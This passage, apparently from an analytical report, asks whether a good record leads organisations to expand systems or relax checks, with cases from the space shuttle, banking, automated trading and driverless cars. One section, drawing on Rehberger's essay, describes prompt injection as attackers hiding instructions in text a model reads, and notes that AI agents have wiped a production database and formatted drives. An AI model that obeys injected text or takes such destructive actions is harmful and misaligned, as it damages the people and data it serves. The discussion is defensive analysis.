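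This result does not show that success breeds complacency, although Strategy+business took it as a sign that it may. If an organisation learns nothing from success, it is as safe after a long clean record as when it started, whereas the per-use claim requires it to be more dangerous.

The method also has a serious problem, because it can find effects of past results where there are none. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list Madsen and Desai's paper among several that share a general approach, estimating the chance of failure from running totals of past successes and failures. They applied this approach to random data in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of earlier results. It still tended to show that past failures made another failure less likely and past successes made one more likely.

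If attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them, each group is a string of successes that ends in a failure. The failure always comes when the group's total of successes is highest, so success appears to raise the risk of failure even if nobody has become careless. A second problem is that running totals drift over time, which makes such chance patterns look statistically significant far too often.

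Bennett and Snyder then looked at about 112,000 American liver transplants. The usual method seemed to show that transplant centres learned from failure, but it showed an effect about twice as large in random data. With a method that doesn't produce false results on random data, they found no direct evidence of learning. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the centre's next patient was somewhat more likely to die too. Bennett and Snyder don't claim to have refuted the earlier studies, which differ in their details. But the bias runs in the same direction as the launch result, so that result's statistical significance doesn't reassure me.

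Other records suggest that some organisations learn from success as well as failure. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre that advises on space programmes, finds that rockets become more reliable as experience with their vehicle family grows. Garzón‐Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, found that past success helped companies develop new drugs more than past late-stage failure did.

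Launches are also a poor guide to rare failures. About one in eleven launches failed, so most organisations soon had a failure to learn from. A company whose AI system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks may expand deployment many times before it has one.

### Drug companies after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied what drug companies did as well as how things turned out. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, they argue that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency and innovation, but that the company later drifts back. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, the study covered 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004. After a serious drug error, firms ran more extensive clinical trials and published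 more articles on the results, but this focus on safety faded.

Polidoro thinks that early success in preventing a repeat gives firms a false sense of security. That would support the part of the expansion claim about checking, but the same pattern could arise because public attention fades, new products start to seem more urgent, or the people who remember the error leave. A firm that has gone longer without an error has also had more time to forget the last one, so it is hard to separate the effect of success from the effect of time.

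Some relaxation may also be reasonable, since a clean record is some evidence of safety and a firm may have overreacted to the original error. In Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?*, Polidoro says that a period without serious errors doesn't justify a weaker focus on safety, which seems too strong. To show that firms relax too much, researchers would need to measure harm to patients as well as effort spent on safety.

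### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's space shuttle programme is a well-known example of an organisation misled by success. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through a joint and burned into the main fuel tank.

Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas erode or leak past the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in an appendix to the official accident report that NASA had treated the safe return of these flights as evidence of safety. On one flight, erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. Because a test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, NASA claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman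 objected that the design didn't allow for any erosion. Nobody fully understood why the erosion happened, so they couldn't be sure it would stop at a third next time.

In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe a more general process they call fine-tuning. Repeated success makes people more confident that the next attempt will succeed, and engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system based on experience. These adjustments lower the chance of success and continue until something serious goes wrong. If this is right, it supports both the expansion claim and the per-use claim.

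NASA declared the space shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. At the 95% confidence level, four safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53% per flight, and the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch are compatible with a rate as high as about 12%. NASA had other evidence, such as tests of individual parts, but there were too few flights to show on their own that disasters were rare.

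The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* for what happened. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argued that people at NASA had mostly followed procedure. When they found damage, they analysed it, decided the joint was still safe enough, and recorded the risk as acceptable. That decision then became the standard for judging the next case, so damage the original design didn't allow became normal without anyone deciding to be reckless.

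Challenger's last launch also took the shuttle into harder conditions. The temperature was just below freezing, and no shuttle had launched below 53°F (12°C), according to Duffner Engineering's *Space Shuttle Challenger*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a few engineers had repeatedly warned about the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept them from stopping the launch.

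*Challenger*, Cherry's teaching note on a statistical study of the disaster, illustrates the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. In the discussion before the launch, people looked only at the temperatures of the seven flights with seal damage and saw no clear pattern. Among all the flights, the four launched below 65°F all had damaged seals, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The scholars whom Geddes criticised made a similar mistake by looking only at countries with fast growth.

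Shuttle flights resumed in 1988. On the second mission, a piece of insulation broke off a booster and gouged about 700 of the tiles that protected the shuttle Atlantis from heat, according to Big Think. Atlantis returned safely, and the shuttles went on to complete more than 80 safe flights in a row. This run could have been due to better practice or to luck. If the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of a run that long was more than 40%. If the risk was 1 in 50, the chance was a little under 20%.

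In 2002, foam insulation came off during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up. Early the next year, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up during its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern that led to the Challenger disaster. NASA's design requirements didn't allow debris to hit the shuttle, but after many safe returns, managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They judged the Atlantis flight by its outcome, just as participants in the near-miss experiments judged a manager whose mission had succeeded by luck.

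### Hindsight and luck

Critics of such histories point out that engineers have to accept some deviations, because complex machines rarely behave exactly as their designers expected and most oddities turn out to be harmless. The Los Angeles Times mentioned a report that the shuttle Discovery had 1,232 parts that could each cause the mission to fail. Investigators focus on the part that did fail, so any earlier decision to accept a problem with it looks like drift. They seldom count similar decisions about parts that never caused trouble.

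Vaughan partly agreed, arguing that the warnings about the seals had seemed weak, mixed or routine at the time. Kroll and colleagues likewise say we should generally assume that people who run such systems act in good faith on the information they have.

A run of successes followed by a disaster doesn't prove that anyone became less careful. If the risk of disaster is 1 in 50 on every attempt, there will usually be a long run of successes before the first disaster. In *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, Denrell, Fang and Liu discuss many patterns in organisations that random variation could explain.

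These criticisms weaken the claim that the shuttle became more dangerous over time, but they don't answer Feynman's objection to NASA accepting damage whose cause it didn't understand. People could have raised that objection before either accident, which suggests a test of drift that doesn't depend on hindsight. Investigators can check whether an organisation relaxed its standard after seeing a problem, and whether it had learned anything new about the cause or was relying only on the fact that nothing bad had happened yet.

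### Calm markets and banking crises

Financial records avoid much of the hindsight problem because they include calm periods that ended well. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether long periods of low stock-market volatility make banking crises more likely. Their data cover 60 countries, up to 211 years and 259 banking crises.

For each country and year, they calculated how much monthly inflation-adjusted stock returns varied. They compared this with the country's long-run trend, using only data up to and including that year, so that later events couldn't affect what counted as calm. They then tested whether volatility over the previous few years predicted the start of a crisis, after accounting for factors such as income, inflation, government debt and political institutions.

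The level of volatility didn't predict crises after these adjustments, but unusually low volatility did. When volatility had averaged one percentage point further below its trend over the previous five years, the yearly chance of a crisis was about one percentage point higher. That is a large difference, since a typical rich country has a crisis only about once in 37 years. The effect was smaller after one or two calm years, which fits the idea that people need time to get used to calm.

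Danielsson and colleagues also found evidence of how this happens. In more recent data, after long calm periods, lending was unusually high and financial institutions had borrowed more relative to their capital. This is some of the best evidence outside the laboratory for a version of the expansion claim, because it links good conditions first to more risk-taking and then to harm.

But the link doesn't appear everywhere. Danielsson and colleagues found no significant relationship in data from 1800 to 1913, which they attribute to the small role of stock markets at the time. They also found none in 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, with either of two lists of crises. They think this sample had too few crises, but the relationship may also depend heavily on the period and countries studied.

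The study can't fully establish cause, either. Confidence that the government would rescue failing banks, for example, could both calm markets and encourage lending. The results also don't show whether lenders were too optimistic, since they could have understood the risks, as in the model behind the volatility paradox. And the study doesn't test the net-harm claim, because it doesn't weigh the cost of crises against the benefits of extra lending in calm years.

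Banks often use recent volatility to calculate how much risk they can take, so a calm period automatically allows them to take larger positions, even if no one becomes overconfident. Danielsson and colleagues discuss this mechanism, among others. A company could create the same problem by giving an AI agent more autonomy whenever its recent error rate falls below a fixed level. If the recent period happened to contain no rare failures, the rule would give the agent more autonomy than the evidence justifies.

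### The comparison with AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that companies increasingly let language models take consequential actions even though the models don't reliably follow instructions and are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies reduce human oversight. In his words, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

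Rehberger expects this to happen through "temporary" shortcuts that gradually become normal, especially when companies compete to be first. He notes that agents have already wiped a production database and formatted hard drives. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a comment on the essay, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a disaster that made headlines.

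The comparison with the shuttle is strongest where companies know about a weakness, don't know how to fix it, and carry on because it hasn't yet hurt them. In one respect, a clean record is even less reassuring for AI agents than it was for the shuttle. The chance of cold weather didn't depend on the shuttle's value, but attackers may ignore an AI system until it has access to enough money or data to be worth attacking. Expanding deployment could then raise the risk of each use even if the system and its checks stayed the same.

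The comparison is weaker in other respects. NASA had only 24 flights to learn from before Challenger's last launch, while a popular AI agent may complete millions of tasks, so its more common failures will soon show up. NASA also had a design standard that the damaged seals didn't meet. Many companies never had a comparable standard for AI agents, so it is hard to say whether they have drifted. A company that gave an agent too much freedom from the start would look much like one that removed its checks after a run of success, and Rehberger's essay has no data that could distinguish the two.

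*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll and colleagues, July 2026) argues more broadly that good test results don't make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people and organisations around it. "AUC" stands for "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model performs on a test. Kroll and colleagues identify six problems that have contributed to past disasters, including poor perception of risk, constant rushing and a reluctance to hear bad news, and give examples of each in AI.

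Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 is especially relevant to pilot deployments. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe. But the version in the new airliner differed in important ways, which Boeing didn't explain to the people flying it, and fatal crashes followed. The subsystem's good record helped to justify using it in conditions that the record didn't cover.

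Most of the paper's other examples give less support to the expansion claim. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, ignored bad results rather than trusting good ones. Its own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. Several of the six problems, such as rushing and poor incentives, could also cause a company to expand an AI system after a mediocre pilot.

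Kroll and colleagues chose their cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how much each problem raises the risk. They say the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the technology industry. If so, many companies must have them without suffering a disaster, and a list of preconditions won't identify which companies are in danger. Warnings missed at AI companies are more direct evidence than the shuttle, but they have the same limitation because they usually become public only after something has gone wrong.

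The paper also describes a practice that could prevent drift. In *site reliability engineering*, which many large technology companies use to keep their services running, managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds that limit, they delay new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult. The practice works best for failures common enough to count, such as short outages.

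Companies that use AI agents probably already have the records needed for a better test. Their logs often show when they removed an approval step or gave an agent access to a new system. Researchers could compare many companies that face the same competitors, including some that had no serious incidents, and see whether they loosened controls more after months without failures than after months with minor ones.

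## Case reports from automated trading

Trading firms let software buy and sell without a person approving each order long before AI agents existed. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators can sometimes reconstruct a failure second by second. Three well-documented failures, from 2007, 2010 and 2012, all involved methods or systems that had worked for years. This alone is weak evidence that early success leads to riskier use, since almost anything that fails after years of use worked until then. Stronger evidence would show that the good record led someone to take more risk.

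### August 2007: borrowing more as returns fell

On 7, 8 and 9 August 2007, several hedge funds that pick shares with computer models lost far more than their models had led them to expect. Some had been among the most consistently profitable funds of their kind. Newspapers reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%, and Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

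The funds kept their trades secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same general type. Every day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. It puts equal amounts on each side, so market-wide moves should make little difference. It makes money if prices tend to reverse after a sharp move.

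Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to growing competition, better technology and calmer markets, among other things. Money still kept coming in, and the average fund in the two relevant categories of a hedge-fund database grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. Khandani and Lo argue that managers borrowed more to keep delivering the returns investors had come to expect.

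They had no data on how much the funds actually borrowed, so they calculated how much leverage the simulated strategy would have needed each year to match its 1998 return. Leverage here means the total size of the bets on both sides divided by investors' money. A fund with $100 million that buys $100 million of shares and bets against another $100 million has leverage of 2:1. The last column of the table shows what the strategy would have lost over 7–9 August 2007 at each year's leverage, based on its loss of 6.85% at 2:1.

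| Year | Average daily return at 2:1 | Leverage needed to match 1998 | Loss on 7–9 August 2007 at that leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0:1 | 7% |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6:1 | 9% |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5:1 | 9% |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0:1 | 10% |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8:1 | 27% |
| 2007 | 0.13% | 9.0:1 | 31% |

On these figures, a fund that had borrowed enough to keep its returns at the 1998 level would have lost more than four times as much as one that had let its returns fall.

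Khandani and Lo also simulated the week with leverage of 8:1. The strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday. A fund that kept its bets the same size all week would have lost only 1.7%. But many funds cut their positions as they lost money, so they pushed prices further against everyone else and missed part of the rebound.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund suddenly sold its holdings, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales moved prices against funds with similar holdings, which then sold too, much like the specialists in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model. The American stock market as a whole rose on the first two days, and Friday's rebound suggests that the strategy still worked. In a follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), Khandani and Lo found evidence that the trouble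 had begun in July, and that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell suddenly withdrew money from 8 August.

This case gives some support to the expansion claim. Good returns probably attracted the money that crowded the strategy, and they set the expectations that managers borrowed to meet. Khandani and Lo add that strategies of this kind tend to smooth out price movements, and that managers use the resulting low measured volatility to justify more leverage. But a manager who borrows to offset falling returns is responding to worse results, which is nearly the opposite of expanding after a good pilot. Competition also mattered, because a manager who cut leverage when rivals didn't would have fallen behind them.

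The per-use claim fits better. Leverage put more of each investor's money at risk, and crowding seems to have made the bets themselves more dangerous. In August 1998, when Russia's default set off a similar spiral of forced selling in bonds, the simulated strategy was barely affected. In 2007, it lost 6.85% in three days even without extra borrowing. This evidence comes from one simulated strategy, and Khandani and Lo urge scepticism about their own conclusions.

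It is unclear whether the strategies did more harm than good. Khandani and Lo compare the strategies' small, steady gains and occasional large losses to a gamble with a 98% chance of winning $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million. The gamble gains $78,000 on average, so someone who can afford the loss may reasonably take it. Someone who took it once a month would have a 78% chance of avoiding a loss in the first year, so a good first year would be little help in judging the risk.

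### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual-fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a report by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The report found that the group used a program designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

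A program like this sells fastest when trading is heaviest. On the three previous days, traders exchanged about 2.4 million contracts a day, or about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to sell all 75,000. But volume jumps when traders rush to resell what they have just bought, and the program then sells faster even if no new buyers have arrived. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, five times the pace that normal volume would have allowed.

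By 2:45, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its earlier level. Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

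High-frequency traders, whose software trades very rapidly and seldom holds anything for long, were obvious suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts on that day and the three days before it. Sixteen high-frequency accounts had handled about a third of the volume on the earlier days. During the crash, the relationship between their trading and price changes stayed the same, and they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000, and prices fell significantly further. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made volatility worse. In the final version, the researchers avoid claims about cause.

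The fast traders hadn't become less reliable, then. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the mutual-fund group wanted to sell 75,000. Few people would notice that limit on an ordinary day, so they would learn little from years of easy trading about what happens when someone has to sell much more than these traders will hold. The E-mini market also had no traders with a duty to keep buying.

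The crash would support the expansion claim if the mutual-fund group had ignored price because earlier automated sales had gone smoothly, but four days of trading data can't show that this was the reason. A crude selling rule, an unusually large order and an already volatile market are enough to explain the crash. Testing the per-use claim would require comparing the frequency of such crashes per contract traded before and after fast traders became important. Assessing net harm would require weighing the losses of that half hour against any savings automation brings investors on all the other days.

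### Knight Capital

The brokerage firm Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software led to a loss of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. If anything had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept trading after the order was complete.

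In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete at the same time. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

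On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades, totalling 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent 97 e-mails that referred to the router and to an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

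The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it, and the main monitoring tool didn't display it. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Staff then increased the damage by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which allowed Power Peg to start on those as well.

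Knight had also had an earlier, smaller loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight responded by restricting the hours of the system involved, making it stop after a trade, and adding an item to a checklist. It didn't check more broadly whether it could stop mistaken orders from its other systems.

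Of the three cases, Knight gives the expansion claim the weakest support. The SEC's order contains no evidence that anyone at Knight was reassured by Power Peg's nine quiet years, though they may have made it seem harmless. The firm's recent record was not clean either, as it had lost $7.5 million ten months earlier. Knight changed its software because the exchange was launching a new programme, which the SEC had approved less than a month before. A reused setting, a missed server and software that could lose $10 million a minute are enough to explain the disaster.

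Each order on the eighth server became more dangerous because of a faulty change, not because a good record had led to weaker checks. Whoever traded with Knight gained much of what it lost, so the harm to society was probably well below $460 million.

Installing the code in stages gave Knight little protection. The retail programme didn't begin until 1 August, so Knight couldn't observe during the July stages how the eighth server would handle the programme's orders.

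### Limits, halts and kill switches

The SEC's market access rule, the rule most relevant to Knight's failure, was already in force at the time. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear mistaken or duplicated. A broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

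A review led by Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the market access rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the press release *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013). That is less than 3% of what the fault had already cost the firm, so the penalty can't have given it much more reason to be careful.

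The evidence for trading halts is somewhat better. The E-mini's price stopped falling right after the five-second pause, although the selling might have been about to end anyway. The pause covered only one market, which helps explain why some shares kept falling. Later that month, the SEC told Congress that it was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. Short halts are most useful when prices have moved for no good reason and buyers need a moment to notice. They would probably have helped the hedge funds of 2007 less, because those funds' losses built up over three days.

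A *kill switch* lets a firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once. RTS 6, the EU's technical standards for trading algorithms, requires firms to have one and to test their algorithms before using them. If Knight's losses grew evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. But someone has to decide to use the switch. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. An automatic position limit would not have depended on their judgement.

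It is hard to tell how much these rules have reduced losses. Nordic markets had a flash crash in 2022, four years after the EU's rules took effect. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* reports that regulators followed up in 2024 with a joint review of firms' controls on outgoing orders. One crash doesn't prove that the rules failed, because nobody knows how many others they prevented.

Inspections give a better idea of whether firms follow the rules. In August 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of ten firms that trade with their own money. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports progress in governance, especially in how firms assess themselves and validate their systems. But Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists out-of-date documents, unclear responsibility for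 trade controls, inconsistent testing records and too few resources for surveillance. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that it required two firms to attest to improvements.

Several of these weaknesses resemble Knight's 13 years earlier. But the progress in governance is slight evidence against the idea that controls steadily decay when nothing goes wrong. Outside pressure may explain that progress, since the FCA had published an earlier review in 2018 and written to firms' chief executives in 2023 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

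In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued guidance on algorithmic trading because national authorities were supervising controls, testing and outsourcing in different ways. The guidance also touches on AI, which trading firms now use more widely. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), EU law already treats trading as algorithmic if software decides any aspect of an order beyond where to send it. An AI agent that chooses the price or timing of trades should therefore face the same requirements as older software. Limits on orders and positions should still work well for AI agents, since they don't depend on how the software reaches its decisions. Testing may be less effective, because an AI agent can behave differently in situations that its testers never tried.

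### Systems that expanded without disaster

All three cases are famous because they ended badly, so they have the weakness that Geddes described. Most automated trading seems to have expanded without comparable failures. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes algorithmic firms as a major source of liquidity in many of the most active markets, so other investors rely on them to buy and sell easily. Automated trading is still growing in European shares and derivatives, according to The TRADE's *ESMA issues algorithmic trading-focused briefing*. Even Knight's router generally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012.

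Nobody seems to have published a count of the trading systems that firms expanded after good results, or of how many of those later failed. Regulators could probably produce one. They can already follow individual accounts trade by trade, as Kirilenko and colleagues did, and could ask firms when they raised each system's limits and how profitable it had been before.

Trading may also have a better record than other industries would, because a firm that trades with its own money bears much of the loss from a fault and usually finds out within minutes. Knight's parent company merged with another firm less than a year after the disaster. The economic models imply that a company has weaker reasons for caution if its AI system's mistakes mainly harm customers, especially if the customers take months to notice.

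## Case reports from driverless cars

Unlike a trading fault, a driverless car's failure often hurts a pedestrian or another driver rather than the company that built it. Developers have to do much of their testing on public roads, and American ones must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. This makes their histories easier to follow than those of most companies that deploy AI. Uber, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo all gave their cars more freedom or less supervision after early use, with very different results.

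### Uber

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's early record looked good. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two, a passer-by vandalised it. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one, it struck a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

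But this was the record of the cars and their operators together. Uber's software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained operators to watch for them. So the 50,000 trips were reasonable evidence that a car with attentive people inside could cope with jaywalkers, but hardly any evidence that the car could do so alone.

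Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for the driver. Uber had also set up the cars so that Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking would have avoided hitting the woman in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

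Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second then, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

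Uber could have known that its operators were not always watching the road. It had cameras facing them but rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the footage of the Tempe operator, who had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

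Uber stopped road tests straight after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people back in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed cameras that alerted operators and their supervisors when an operator looked away for several seconds. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

The case supports the per-use claim better than the expansion claim. NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and concluded that removing the second operator had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do. A second operator would probably have objected to the first watching a television show. But we can't tell from one crash how much the change raised the risk per mile, and the operator may have been bored rather than reassured by the system's performance.

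On the expansion claim, neither of Uber's stated reasons for the change was that the cars had done well. The good record may have made the change seem acceptable, and a run of serious crashes would surely have prevented it, but that is a guess about what Uber's managers were thinking. On net harm, Uber had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017, so its test miles in Tempe did not replace anyone else's driving. The death was therefore entirely added harm, unless we count lives that later driverless cars might save because of the tests.

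### Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the one in front, while the driver is supposed to watch the road, as in the trials of lane-centring systems described earlier. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation were among the probable causes of two early crashes involving Autopilot, in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018. After the first crash, the agency urged six carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention.

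In April 2024, NHTSA finished reviewing 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, and that this led to foreseeable misuse. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings. Crashes continued after the recall, so NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the warnings worked.

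These findings show that many drivers weren't watching, but not whether drivers had watched more carefully when their cars were new, which we would need to know to test the expansion claim. They also don't show that Autopilot made each mile more dangerous, because they don't include mileage or the crashes Autopilot prevented.

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). An employee sat in the front of each car to monitor it. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with no monitor in the car.

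Tesla's record with monitors was short. In October 2025, the company told investors that its cars in Austin had covered more than 250,000 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable Austin streets have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so they would average about 0.8 over 250,000 miles. By the rule of three, even if Tesla's cars had no injury crashes over that distance, their true rate could be as high as 12 per million miles, nearly four times the human rate. Tesla would have needed about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars' rate was no higher than that of human drivers. As in Uber's case, miles with a monitor are weak evidence about miles without one, because the monitor may have prevented some crashes. Tesla presumably had other evidence, such as simulations and data from customers' cars.

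Tesla's crash reports aren't enough to tell whether removing the monitors made the cars more dangerous. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that companies don't have to report their mileage or how much of it a person supervised. Without those figures, outsiders can't compare crash rates with and without monitors.

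Tesla clearly expanded its deployment when it removed the monitors, and it did so after about seven months of supervised rides, which fits the expansion claim. But Elon Musk had already said that he expected to remove monitors in much of Austin by the end of 2025. If a company announces the date of an expansion before the results are in, the results are probably not the main cause. The per-use and net-harm claims remain untested for Tesla's robotaxis.

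### Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, is the best-known example of a company whose car was in a serious crash soon after it received a permit to expand. In April 2023, Cruise reported that over its first million driverless miles, most of them in San Francisco, its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions. A million miles is enough to learn something about common collisions but not about deaths.

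On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because the cars had got in the way of firefighters. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favour, said that regulators didn't yet have the data to judge the cars against human drivers, but that he believed the technology could make roads safer. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

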